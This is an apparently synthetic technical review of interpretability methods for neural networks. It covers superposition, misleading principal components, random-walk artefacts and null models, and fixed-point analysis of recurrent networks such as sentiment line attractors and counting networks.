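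The two-variable networks show that whitening makes the axes orthogonal only if the variables are uncorrelated. In the 60-degree network, a and b are independent, so whitening the hidden states puts u and v at right angles. In the network where a and b have a correlation of 0.5, u and v are already at right angles, and whitening moves them to 120 degrees. Both networks have the same covariance matrix, so we can't tell from it whether whitening has corrected the angle or distorted it.

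Park and colleagues tested their inner product on LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They estimated the directions of 27 concepts from pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". Most directions were nearly orthogonal, but those of related concepts, such as verb forms, had larger inner products. When they added the male-to-female direction to the vector for "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word. On similar prompts, the same direction raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but not of "King" against "king".

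Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in a reply, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, that one should expect near-orthogonality whether or not the model has learned anything. They reran a later analysis by Park's group, which applied the same whitening to categories such as animals and mammals. Words for joy came out nearly orthogonal to the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of unrelated words gave the same pattern, and so did random word vectors from an untrained model.

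Word vectors can be orthogonal, or nearly so, whatever the words mean. If a vocabulary has no more words than the space has dimensions, whitening can make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal. In larger vocabularies, high dimension has a similar effect, because the cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. With n = 70, the standard deviation is 0.12, so a typical angle is within about 7 degrees of a right angle. Golechha and colleagues conclude that inner products would have to be clearly smaller than this random baseline to be evidence of anything.

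The larger values among related concepts don't fully answer the objection. French-to-German and French-to-Spanish both subtract the vectors of French words. If the word vectors were random and orthogonal, and both lists used the same French words, the two directions would have a cosine of 0.5. The experiment with "queen" is also weaker evidence than it seems. Adding a vector to λ changes the log-odds of two words by the dot product of the added vector with the difference between the two words' vectors, so the experiment largely measures the same inner products again.

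Researchers still use the method. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats near-zero causal inner products as a sign that a model keeps two concepts separate, which is open to the same objection. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) considers alternative geometries, including one related to Park's, but argues that the usual Euclidean one is not arbitrary. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, rescale their internal states by Euclidean length before reading them, which gives ordinary lengths and the zero vector a special role.

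Park and colleagues did not address the intermediate layers of a language model. In a recurrent network, the hidden state feeds both the readout and the next update, so the update may remove a freedom that the readout allows, as it does with tanh units.

### More variables than dimensions

An n-dimensional space can have at most n mutually orthogonal directions. If a network with n hidden units represents more than n variables along separate directions, some of those directions must therefore overlap, which is called superposition. Reading one variable then also picks up a fraction of any other that overlaps with it. This does little harm if few variables are active at once and a nonlinear function can remove small errors. A linear readout has no such function and can't recover more than n independent values.

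A network that must remember past inputs runs out of orthogonal directions sooner. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a network that has to repeat each of d input features after a delay of τ steps must hold τ + 1 values of each feature at once, or d(τ + 1) in total. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on this task in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*. In a network with linear recurrence and recurrent weight matrix W, an input first moves the state along some direction w, and after s more steps its effect lies along Wˢw. The direction that represents an input therefore changes with each step.

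A network with two hidden units and a delay of three steps must store four values in two dimensions. A fully linear network arranged their directions in a spiral, with the oldest inputs shrinking towards zero. When the researchers added a ReLU after the readout, half the plane became free of interference, because any value stored there gives a negative reading that the ReLU turns into zero. When inputs were rare, the networks used this half for values not yet due for output. The directions from the newest value to the one due then spanned about 270 degrees, compared with about 90 when inputs were frequent.

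Networks with nonlinear recurrence went further and kept all the waiting values in the free half. Sharma and colleagues also gave them five input features of differing importance. With no delay, a two-unit network stored all five features in a pentagon. With a delay of one step it kept only the three most important, with two steps the top two, and with three steps the top one. It either held a feature for the whole delay or dropped it.

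PCA would reveal very little about the pentagon. If the five features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the variance of the states is the same in every direction, 2.5 times that of a single feature. The two eigenvalues are then equal, so PCA would return two arbitrary axes for the five features.

Directions may be oblique for reasons other than superposition, which may not apply to every network in this literature. Sharma and colleagues expect the directions for successive inputs to be orthogonal when a network has enough units, and Elman's small grammar probably did not require more than 70 variables. The task Sharma and colleagues used also involves only recall, and the clearest results depend on inputs being rare.

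### When orthogonal storage pays

When the state has enough dimensions, noise is a reason to keep variables at right angles. If the axes of a and b are at an angle θ, the vector used to read a without picking up b has length 1/sin θ, so it multiplies the variance of noise in the state by 1/sin² θ. This factor is 1 at 90 degrees and 1.33 at 60 degrees, which is probably tolerable, but it is 33 at 10 degrees. New inputs are another reason, since an input that moves the state along the direction used to read a stored value will corrupt that value.

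A shift register avoids such corruption by moving every stored value to a new orthogonal direction at each step, which frees the old direction for the next input. *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks* analyses linear networks that do this in a distributed form, along with networks whose recurrent weights form a random orthogonal matrix. In both, the length of input sequence recoverable from the current state grows in proportion to the number of units.

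Trained networks sometimes store variables in nearly orthogonal subspaces. In *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables* (2021), networks had to report the orientations of two lines received one after the other. Orientation repeats every half turn, so its values form a loop, and the networks stored the two loops in this way. They also moved the memory of the first line to a different subspace while encoding the second, which kept the new input from overwriting it.

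PCA might still fail to separate the two memories. If each loop is a circle of the same size in its own plane, and the two lines' orientations are independent and uniformly distributed, all four eigenvalues are equal. PCA would then find the correct four-dimensional subspace, but its axes could mix the two memories in any proportion.

*Understanding the computation of time using neural network models* (2019) found a similar separation between elapsed time and other information, such as location. The trajectories for different locations were roughly parallel, so a readout for time that works at one location will also work at others.

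But training does not always increase orthogonality. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) studied networks that compared objects in a sequence of images. In most of them, the different values of a feature were less orthogonal in the recurrent network than in the output of the visual network that supplied its input. However, this result concerns the values of one feature rather than separate memories.

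*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory of when networks separate variables. It applies to networks whose activations can't be negative and whose training penalises both activity and large weights. If each hidden unit responds to only one variable, the directions of different variables share no units, so they are orthogonal.

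Suppose two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1. If each variable has its own unit, each unit needs an added constant of 1 to stay non-negative, which adds 1² + 1² = 2 to the penalty. A single unit that carries their sum needs a constant of 2 if both variables can be at −1 together, which adds 4. If their sum never falls below −1, a constant of 1 is enough and adds 1. The penalty is therefore lower for separate units when the extreme values occur together, and lower for mixed units when that combination is missing from the data.

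Dorrell and colleagues studied recurrent networks that had to report both their own position and their distance and direction from a reward. Separate units encoded the two quantities as long as some rooms had randomly placed rewards, even though fixed rewards in the other rooms made the quantities correlated. When every room had its reward in one of two fixed places, individual units began to encode both. In the networks with separate units, the correlated variables lie on orthogonal axes, so the principal components generally do not match the variables.

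Correlation can also mislead an analyst who does not use PCA. In another simulation, a network tracked three objects with correlated positions, and each unit responded to only one of them. When the researchers left one object out of the analysis, the units for that object appeared to respond to a mixture of the other two.

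## What high-variance components miss, and patterns they create

PCA ranks directions by variance, and most analysts look only at the first few. This works well if the network relies on the directions that vary most, but a network can also rely on directions that vary little. Hawes and Nolan's agent depended on a component with only 4.1% of the variance, and depth of embedding appeared on PC11 of Elman's network. Controlled experiments have since measured how large the mismatch can be between a direction's variance and the network's use of it. The leading components can also show waves, arcs and loops that come only from the smoothness of the data.

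### Two answers learned equally well

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a feedforward network on strings of 32 bits. One output unit had to copy one bit, and another had to report whether the sum of four other bits was odd or even. The remaining 27 bits were irrelevant. The two answers are statistically independent. The trained network gave both perfectly on new strings.

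The researchers then used linear regression to predict every unit's activation in the last hidden layer from each answer separately, and calculated the share of the total variance that the predictions captured. The easy answer explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the experiment.

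On the first two components, the hidden states formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy answer. The hard answer had no visible effect, so an analyst could easily have concluded that the network only copied a bit. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still gave the easy answer perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, which required at least four components. Training networks on additional easy answers pushed the hard one into still later components.

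The network can use a direction with so little variance because the readout can compensate with larger weights. Variance is a squared quantity, so a tenfold difference in variance is only about a 3.2-fold difference in distance. If changing the easy answer moves the state by 3.2 and changing the hard one moves it by 1, readout weights 3.2 times as large for the hard answer make the two outputs equally strong. Lampinen and colleagues supported this account by shifting the hidden states along the direction for the hard answer. They could reverse every hard answer without changing any of the easy ones, and this took a smaller shift than reversing the easy answers did.

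### Why the hard answer took less variance

One cause was the order of learning. The network learned the easy answer, a copy of the bit, almost immediately, and the variance due to it kept growing while the network learned the hard one. When the researchers trained a network on the hard answer first, the gap in variance narrowed, but the easy answer still accounted for more.

The other cause is that a network can encode a nonlinear function in several ways that no linear map can convert into one another. For example, it can compute the exclusive-or of X and Y as "X or Y, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These methods use different intermediate quantities, and a regression on the final answer misses any variance due to them. To capture this variance, the researchers repeated the regression with a separate label for every possible pattern of the relevant bits (16 patterns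 for four bits). Most of the gap remained in networks that had learned both answers at once. In networks that had learned the hard answer first, the gap vanished and sometimes reversed slightly, so the two causes together explain most of it.

Rare variables also accounted for less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to training, in which a rare variable effectively receives fewer weight updates. But part of the difference follows from the definition of variance. A variable that is present in a fraction p of the data and moves the state by a distance d contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance. For the same d, this is 0.25d² for a variable present half the time and 0.09d² for one present 10% of the time.

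The bias did not always favour the easy variable. In some image networks, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although the networks learned colour first. In certain small networks, a common training algorithm combined with dropout (randomly switching off units during training) slightly favoured the hard variable. Low variance is therefore not a reliable sign that a variable is complex.

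None of these networks was recurrent, so any conclusion about recurrent networks is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because neither the order of learning nor the variety of nonlinear codes depends on whether a network has feedback. In addition, a recurrent network's activation matrix pools all time steps, so a variable that the network tracks only briefly contributes little variance. Depth of embedding, for instance, varies only in sentences with relative clauses. But feedback can amplify some differences between states and shrink others, so the gap in a recurrent network could be larger or smaller than tenfold.

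Comparisons between networks have the same bias. A common method compares two networks by checking whether the same pairs of inputs produce similar states in both. By this measure, a network trained on both answers looked very similar to one trained only on the easy answer and very different from one trained only on the hard answer. Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a different measure would solve the problem. Ignoring variance altogether would give every direction in the hidden layer equal weight, and most of them are irrelevant to the output.

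### Readouts outside the leading components

Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, studied recurrent networks directly and found that the size of the readout weights largely decides whether the output comes from the leading components. With w for the readout weights of one output and x for the hidden state, the size of the output is

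|z| = ρ × ‖w‖ × ‖x‖

where ρ is the size of the cosine between w and x. Suppose a network has 256 hidden units with activations of about 1 in size, so that ‖x‖ is about 16, and the task requires an output of about 1. If ‖w‖ is 1/16, ρ has to be close to 1, and the readout must point along the directions in which the state is large. If ‖w‖ is 1, ρ has to be about 1/16, which is an angle of about 86 degrees and no closer than two random directions in that space would typically be.

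Dynamics are called aligned when the readout lies largely within the leading components, and oblique when it lies mostly outside them. The name "oblique" is a little confusing, because the readout is then almost at right angles to the leading components.

For their main example, the researchers trained networks on an abstract version of a cycling task for monkeys. A brief pulse at the start tells the network whether its two outputs should trace a circle clockwise or anticlockwise. One network had small output weights and the other had large ones, and training changed only the recurrent weights. Both learned the task, and the overall spread of their hidden states was similar, but their leading components were very different:

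| | Small output weights | Large output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Components needed for 90% of the variance | 4 | 5 |
| Fit to the output from two components (R²) | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| Components needed for an R² above 0.9 | 2 | 8 |

In the network with large weights, the trajectories for the two conditions turned in the same direction on the first two components, even though the outputs turned in opposite directions. The movements that produced the correct output appeared only in components with little variance. Someone who saw only the usual plot of the first two components would misjudge how the hidden states relate to the behaviour.

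The leading components still mattered to this network, because briefly pushing the state along them permanently shifted the timing of the output. A push of the same size along the output weights made the output jump, but the output soon returned to its normal course. The leading components carried the motion that keeps the network going, and the output was a small addition to that motion.

The results were similar in networks with 512 units on five tasks, even when training could change all the weights. Output weights that started small grew somewhat but remained much smaller than those that started large. Standard software starts with large output weights, so a researcher who uses the default settings should not expect to find the output in the leading components.

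Networks with large output weights also differed more from one another after learning the same task. The difference was greatest for the cycling task and smallest for the three-channel memory task. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found such similar arrangements of resting states on that memory task, so their result may depend partly on the choice of task.

### Why feedback makes the difference

A network with large output weights could still have a readout aligned with the leading components if it made only very small changes to its activity, all of them along the readout. Feedforward networks with large output weights often learn this way, which researchers call lazy learning. In a recurrent network, each change feeds back into the next state, so a small signal has to persist through repeated updates.

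Schuessler and colleagues trained networks without noise to produce a sine wave, and problems arose with both weak and strong initial recurrent weights. If the initial weights are weak, activity in the untrained network dies out, and training produces a tiny cycle that barely sustains itself. Adding noise afterwards destroys this cycle. If the initial weights are strong, activity in the untrained network is chaotic, meaning that small differences between states grow quickly. Training then produces a lazy solution, whose weight changes are too small to remove the chaos, and the output is correct only for the length of time used in training.

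Noise during training rules out both solutions. The network instead forms a robust cycle with large activations, where the squashing function flattens and helps hold the state in place. When the states and output weights are both large, they must be nearly orthogonal, or the output would be far too big. Training also slowly builds negative feedback along the readout, because large output weights amplify any noise in that direction. This feedback makes random fluctuations along the readout smaller than those along a randomly chosen direction. In such a network, a direction can have low variance because the output depends on it.

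The argument did not fully hold for a linear network with a constant input, which developed the negative feedback but not oblique dynamics. Some differences between networks with small and large output weights were also less pronounced when the initial recurrent weights were small.

Recordings from monkeys suggest a continuum rather than two separate types. In monkeys performing the cycling task, the correlation ρ between neural activity and the best readout of hand velocity was only 0.04 to 0.07. When monkeys moved a cursor through a brain–computer interface, it was 0.17 to 0.23. A higher value is expected in these interface experiments because researchers typically choose the readout to lie within the leading components.

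### Waves without an oscillation

Leading components can also show patterns that are absent from the data. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) describes components that oscillate when nothing in the data does. Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in their commentary, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, that this happens with signals that change smoothly and with brief signals that occur at slightly different times.

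A derivation in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how time shifts do this. Suppose every unit responds with the same bump-shaped signal z(t), but unit i has strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Its activation is then

aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

where z′ is the rate of change of z. Without the shifts, all the states would lie on a single line. The shifts add another direction, with one entry aᵢτᵢ per unit, along which the state follows z′. Since z′ is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls, the score on this component looks like one cycle of a wave. The next term in the approximation adds a component with three alternating peaks and troughs.

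These components can be large. Suppose the bump is a normal curve and its shifts are normally distributed with the same standard deviation as the curve. The first three components of a long recording from many units then explain about 73%, 20% and 5% of the variance, so an analyst might report three signals when there is only one.

The derivation concerns neurons recorded in different sessions, where the shifts come from variations in the animal's timing. A researcher can record all the units of an artificial network at once, which removes this source of shifts. But the hidden units may themselves respond with different delays. The additional components then describe those delays correctly, but they still don't represent additional variables.

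Smoothness can produce waves without any shifts. If w is a principal component, then XᵀX w = μ w for some number μ, and multiplying both sides by X gives XXᵀ(X w) = μ(X w). The scores on that component over time, X w, are therefore an eigenvector of XXᵀ, the matrix of dot products between the centred states at every pair of time steps. When the dot product of two states depends only on how far apart they are in time, the eigenvectors of this matrix are sine and cosine waves, apart from effects at the ends of the recording. If the states also change slowly, the slowest waves have the most variance. Dyer and Kording point out that very different datasets can therefore have similar components, which makes it hard to assign a specific meaning to any of them.

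### Cosines from a random walk

A random walk is the simplest process that has memory but no direction or cycle. At every step it adds an independent random vector to the state, x(t) = x(t−1) + ξ(t). Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, calculated its principal components for a long walk of n steps with many more dimensions than steps. The score on component k follows cos(πkt/n), and the component explains a share of

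6/(π²k²)

of the variance. This gives 61% for PC1, 15% for PC2 and 7% for PC3. In a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves matched the predicted ones closely.

The regularity comes from adding up the steps. The steps have the same variance at every frequency, but a slow wave builds up for longer before it reverses. A wave k times as fast reaches 1/k of the height, so it has 1/k² of the variance. The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, and dividing 1/k² by that sum gives the formula, 6/(π²k²).

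Such a walk looks low-dimensional by the usual measures, even if it takes place in thousands of dimensions. Its participation ratio is (π²/6)² divided by π⁴/90, or exactly 2.5, and 12 components capture 95% of the variance.

Plots of two components look even more orderly. PC2 against PC1 is a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1. Later pairs go round the centre repeatedly, always in the same direction:

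| Components plotted | Turns around the centre |
|---|---|
| PC1 and PC2 | 0.65 |
| PC3 and PC4 | 1.7 |
| PC5 and PC6 | 2.7 |

Adding a constant drift to the random walk does not remove the pattern. PC1 follows the drift, and the later components behave like those of a walk without drift. A pull towards a resting point, however, weakens the pattern in long recordings. If each step removes a fraction α of the state, the process looks like a random walk at first, but over periods much longer than 1/α steps, many components have similar variances. The strongly contracting networks discussed earlier are therefore less prone to this artefact than networks that hold information for a long time.

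The blog post *the purposeful drunkard* shows that the effect also appears under milder conditions. A path of 250 points in 25 dimensions already looks suspiciously orderly. According to the post, plots of a transformer's activations from layer to layer can mislead in the same way, since each layer adds its result to the previous state. PC1 of a random walk grows along the path and PC2 peaks midway, and analysts have read curves with these shapes as one quantity that grows with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers.

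### Checking a curve against a null model

Such a curve can still contain information. A commenter on the post argues that when a process develops in stages, PC1 tends to act as a "developmental clock", and PC2 tends to turn at the midpoint of the development, even if this is far from the middle of the recording. In a plain random walk, the turning point comes halfway through. A turning point clearly away from the middle would therefore show that the state did not move at a constant pace, but not what was developing. The commenter had seen the effect in several systems but had only part of a proof.

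A null model produces artificial data that lack the structure being tested for but otherwise resemble the real data as closely as possible. If the same analysis gives the same result for both, that result is not evidence of the structure. Common methods for choosing the number of components cannot replace this comparison. In *Spurious Factor Analysis*, Onatski and Wang (2021) studied high-dimensional data that wander over time, as economic data often do, but have no common factors. A few components accounted for nearly all the variation, and both the eigenvalue plot and the standard statistical criteria indicated a few factors.

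Another commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* suggests a permutation test, which shuffles the data to break their correlations and compares the eigenvalues before and after. Reordering whole time steps leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, because PCA ignores their order. Shuffling each unit's history separately destroys its smoothness over time as well as the correlations between units, so a random walk would easily pass the test and look like meaningful structure.

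A better null model for a trajectory adds up its steps, the differences between successive states, in random order, and PCA is then repeated on the new path. This path has the same start, end and step sizes as the original, so a curve that also appears in the shuffled paths doesn't depend on the order of the steps. The null model is still too weak if successive steps tend to point the same way, because a network that merely changes direction slowly would then differ from its shuffled versions. The steps of the artificial paths would need to have the same tendency.

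Changing the length of the recording is a simple test for cycles, because a real cycle in the network would keep the same period. The wave on component k of a random walk instead repeats every 2n/k steps, where n is the number of steps in the recording. On PC5, the period is about 26 steps in a recording of 64 steps and 51 in a recording of 128.

One can also compute the components from some sequences and project the states from new sequences onto them. If the states in each sequence were independent random walks in a high-dimensional space, the new paths would hardly move along those components. Elman's path for relative clauses passed an informal version of this test.

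### Orbits in a recurrent-depth language model

These tests matter for a recent kind of language model that is recurrent in depth, meaning that for every token (a word or part of a word), it passes a state through the same block of layers many times before producing an output. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes one with 3.5 billion parameters, in which each token's state consists of 5,280 numbers and starts out random. The paper plots the paths of these states on six principal components, calculated from all the tokens in a sequence together, and reports that some paths form orbits.

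A sequence of 50 tokens with 64 repetitions gives 3,200 states, fewer than the 5,280 dimensions, and the random-walk pattern is strong in this range. In a PCA of a single token's path, a random walk would produce nearly three turns on PC5 and PC6.

Pooling the tokens changes the prediction. If 50 tokens took independent random walks of similar size, the slowest movement of each would have far more variance than any faster one. The first six components would then mix these slow movements, and each token's path would look almost straight. Independent random walks, the simplest null model, therefore do not explain orbits in a pooled plot. But real tokens are not independent, because they pass through the same layers and exchange information through attention. If they share much of their movement, the shared part could behave like a single random walk and give all of them similar loops. A suitable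 null model should match the number of tokens and repetitions and the amount of shared movement.

If a token follows the same orbit from many random starting states, the orbit can't be due to chance in the starting state. A real orbit should also keep the same period when the model runs for 128 repetitions instead of 64.

Some of the paper's other measurements don't depend on PCA. One is the distance between each token's state and its own state after 128 repetitions. By this measure, tokens converge at very different speeds, and especially slowly at the key part of a question. The distance can also help distinguish a lasting orbit, where it would keep rising and falling, from a spiral that ends at a resting point, where it would shrink towards zero.

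The repetitions clearly help. On a set of school-level arithmetic problems, the model solved none with one repetition and about 42% with 32, under the more lenient scoring method. That result doesn't show that the orbits contribute, because the same repetitions also move the state in thousands of other directions. A direct test would suppress the circular movement, leave the rest of the state alone, and check whether the model's answers get worse.

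## Fixed points, local dynamics and non-orthogonal modes

Clustering and PCA both use recorded hidden states and ignore their order. For an artificial network, researchers also know the exact rule that turns each state into the next. They can study this rule directly by finding the states it leaves unchanged, called fixed points, and working out what it does to nearby states. This gives another set of axes, based on how long the network retains a change along each axis rather than how much the states vary along it. These axes are usually not perpendicular to each other.

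### Fixed points and how to find them

A fixed point is a hidden state that the update maps to itself while the input stays constant, so h* = F(h*, x*). Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, give an example with one hidden unit that has a self-weight of 10 and a bias of −5. Its logistic update has fixed points at about 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993. At 0.5, the slope of the update is 2.5, so each step multiplies a small deviation by about 2.5 and the state moves away. At the other two points, the slope is 0.07, so a small deviation almost vanishes in one step. Unless it starts at exactly 0.5, the unit ends up near 0 or near 1, so it can store one bit.

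With many hidden units, the Jacobian J takes the place of the slope. The entry in row i and column j of this matrix is the change in unit i's next activation per small change in unit j's current one. For an SRN, J is the recurrent matrix W with each row multiplied by the slope of the squashing function at that unit. If d(t) is the deviation of the state from the fixed point, then close to that point

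d(t) ≈ J d(t−1)

Each step multiplies a deviation along an eigenvector of J by the eigenvalue λ. The deviation decays if |λ| < 1, grows if |λ| > 1, and persists if λ is close to 1. A negative λ makes the state alternate between sides of the fixed point, and a pair of complex eigenvalues makes it rotate. The time constant 1/|ln|λ|| is the number of steps a decaying deviation takes to shrink to 37% of its size. It is 9.5 steps for λ = 0.9 and 1.4 steps for λ = 0.5.

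Running a network will lead to fixed points that attract the state from every direction, but not to those that repel it in some directions. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, find both kinds by optimisation:

1. Run the trained network on its task and save some hidden states as starting points.
2. From each one, adjust the state, not the weights, to minimise q, which is half the squared speed of the state.
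3. Keep the points where q is zero or very small.
4. Compute the Jacobian at each point, with its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
5. Start the network just beside the unstable points and follow it to see which regions they connect.

Their networks change continuously in time, so a deviation persists when its eigenvalue is near 0 rather than 1. For networks that update in steps, one can look for fixed points by minimising the squared distance between a state and the next state.

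Sussillo and Barak applied the method to a 1,000-unit network that had learned the three-channel memory task. From 600 starting points they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of remembered signs. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. The other 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. Such a saddle draws in states from almost everywhere around it and sends them towards one of two memories.

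To check that the network uses the saddles, Sussillo and Barak varied the size of one input pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the trajectory came closer to a saddle, until it crossed to the other memory. The first three principal components displayed the fixed points well, but the pulses moved the state in other dimensions, so they had to use the input direction as an axis to plot the crossing.

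### Why the modes are oblique

Suppose the Jacobian at some fixed point is

```
J =   0.9   1
      0     0.5
```

The right eigenvectors of J, the directions r with J r = λ r, are (1, 0) for the eigenvalue 0.9 and (1, −0.4) for 0.5. They are only 22 degrees apart. Each eigenvector and its eigenvalue form a mode of the network. The mode with eigenvalue 0.9 is slow, and the one with 0.5 is fast. A matrix J has a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors only if JJᵀ = JᵀJ. Symmetric matrices meet this condition, but training does not generally force unit 1 to affect unit 2 exactly as unit 2 affects unit 1.

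Now let an input push the state by one unit along the second coordinate. We can write this push as a sum of the two modes:

(0, 1) = 2.5 × (1, 0) − 2.5 × (1, −0.4)

The two parts then decay at their own rates:

| Steps after the input | Deviation of the state | Amount on the slow mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 2.50 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 2.25 |
| 3 | (1.51, 0.13) | 1.82 |
| 10 | (0.87, 0.00) | 0.87 |

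A unit input along the first coordinate, where the slow mode lies, puts 1 unit on that mode, of which 0.35 remains after ten steps. The network retains an input orthogonal to the slow mode 2.5 times as strongly. The deviation caused by the orthogonal input grows to 1.5 times its original length before it shrinks, even though both eigenvalues are below 1.

The left eigenvectors, which satisfy ℓᵀJ = λℓᵀ, explain the factor of 2.5. For the slow mode, ℓ is (1, 2.5), scaled so that its dot product with (1, 0) is 1. The amount that an input writes to the slow mode is its dot product with ℓ, which is 1 for (1, 0), 2.5 for (0, 1) and 0 for (1, −0.4). The network thus holds the memory along the right eigenvector, while the left eigenvector determines which inputs write to it. The two differ for the same reason that an oblique variable has one direction for moving the state and another for reading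 the variable's value.

PCA can show at most the right eigenvectors. If random inputs of equal variance drive both coordinates of this linear system, PC1 explains 95% of the variance and lies 3 degrees from the slow mode's right eigenvector, but 65 degrees from its left eigenvector. PC2 lies 65 degrees from the fast mode's right eigenvector. The left eigenvector depends on how later updates transform an input, which PCA does not take into account.

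One objection to measuring the angles between a linear network's modes is that a change of coordinates can alter them. The eigenvalues stay the same, and since they determine how long a memory lasts, that duration is a property of the computation.

The amount on a single mode can still be misleading when two eigenvalues are close. If the 0.5 in the example were 0.89, the right eigenvectors would be 0.6 degrees apart, and the same unit input would put 100 units on one mode and −100 on the other. These nearly cancel, so the deviation would never reach a length of 4. It then makes more sense to study the two modes together.

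### A line of fixed points in sentiment networks

A network that has to remember a continuous quantity needs a stable state for every value. A line attractor is a line or curve of fixed points that draws in states from the sides but doesn't move them along its length. At each point on it, the Jacobian has one eigenvalue near 1, whose right eigenvector points along the line, and the other eigenvalues are smaller.

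Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, found this arrangement in networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. They trained four types of network on three collections of reviews, and their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three principal components explained about 90% of the variance of its hidden states, while the states of an untrained LSTM varied along far more dimensions.

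When the researchers started the trained network from typical states and gave it no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. Their search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve that ran in the same direction as the readout weights. Smoothness in the recorded trajectories can't explain this curve, because the search tests the network's update directly.

The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100 words. The average review was about 175 words long. Over that length, a word's effect on the slowest mode would decay to about 84% of its initial size, and its effect on the next two to about 17%.

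Maheswaranathan and colleagues then used the left and right eigenvectors to work out how each word affects the state. Each word causes an immediate change in the state. The dot product of this change with the slowest mode's left eigenvector was large for positive and negative words, with opposite signs, and near zero for neutral ones. The right eigenvector pointed along the curve. A word like "great" therefore moves the state one way along the curve and "horrible" moves it the other way, so the state's position is a running total of the evidence.

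The result was similar in nearly all the networks, though one plain recurrent network also had an unstable oscillation. The mechanism ignores word order, which seems to reduce accuracy only a little on this task. A classifier based only on which words occur was 93.4% accurate on Yelp, against 95.1% for the LSTM, and on IMDB film reviews it was more accurate than all four types of network.

The linear approximation worked well only over short stretches. Predicting one step ahead from the nearest fixed point gave an error of about 10%, but the errors accumulated over many steps, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM. Adding up evidence linearly is therefore enough for most of the task, but a single linear system cannot adequately replace the LSTM's own updates.

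Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that they had missed a mechanism for phrases like "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) looked for one using an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the next four. A GRU trained on this task had the same line attractor and faster modes linked to the two modifiers. The mode for "extremely" lasted about one step. An analyst looking only at the leading components could easily miss such brief modes.

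*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes the attractor for N classes as a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four.

The modes of an attractor don't always identify the variables the network stores in it. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to output the average of the last two input pulses, which requires it to store two values. They found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, with two eigenvalues near zero at each point. As in PCA, equal eigenvalues leave the choice of axes arbitrary, so the eigenvectors identify the sheet but may not separate the latest pulse from the one before it.

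### Counting without a finite set of states

Fixed points can also explain a memory that clustering describes badly. In the language aⁿbⁿ, each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A network can't predict when the first b will come, but after seeing it, the network can predict the remaining b's and the a that begins the next string. No finite automaton can do this for every n.

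Wiles and Elman trained 20 networks with two hidden units on strings with *n* from 1 to 11. Both units oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected one whose activation would rise with every *a*, like a counter. After two million training inputs, one network generalized beyond its training strings, predicting correctly up to *n* = 18.

Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, analysed this kind of solution further, and Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, explain it with fixed points. While the network reads a's, its input is constant, so the update has a fixed point of its own. The update for b has a different one:

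| Symbol | Fixed point | Main eigenvalue | Effect of each repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.44, 0.03) | −0.775 | Moves the state closer |
| b | (0.05, 0.41) | −1.36 | Moves the state away |

A linear approximation shows how this counts. Suppose the state starts at a distance D from the fixed point for a, and the first b transfers the remaining deviation to the other fixed point. After n a's and n b's, the deviation is

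(−0.775)ⁿ × (−1.36)ⁿ × D ≈ 1.05ⁿ × D

If the two eigenvalues were exact reciprocals, the deviation would return to D for every n, and one threshold in the readout could signal the end of any string. The state would be on the opposite side of the fixed point one b before the end, and on the same side as its final position, at 54% of the final distance, two b's before the end. With positive eigenvalues, the state would already be at 74% of the final distance one b before the end, which leaves a narrower range for the threshold. This may be why Wiles and colleagues found that networks without the oscillation usually generalised less well.

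The count is encoded in the remaining distance to the fixed point, so the states don't fall into a finite set of clusters. In the linear approximation, the states after 20 and 22 a's are only 0.0024 × D apart, but one requires 20 b's and the other 22. Any finite clustering will eventually group states that require different numbers of b's. PCA wouldn't reveal the mechanism either, because the mechanism depends on how the updates for a and b match.

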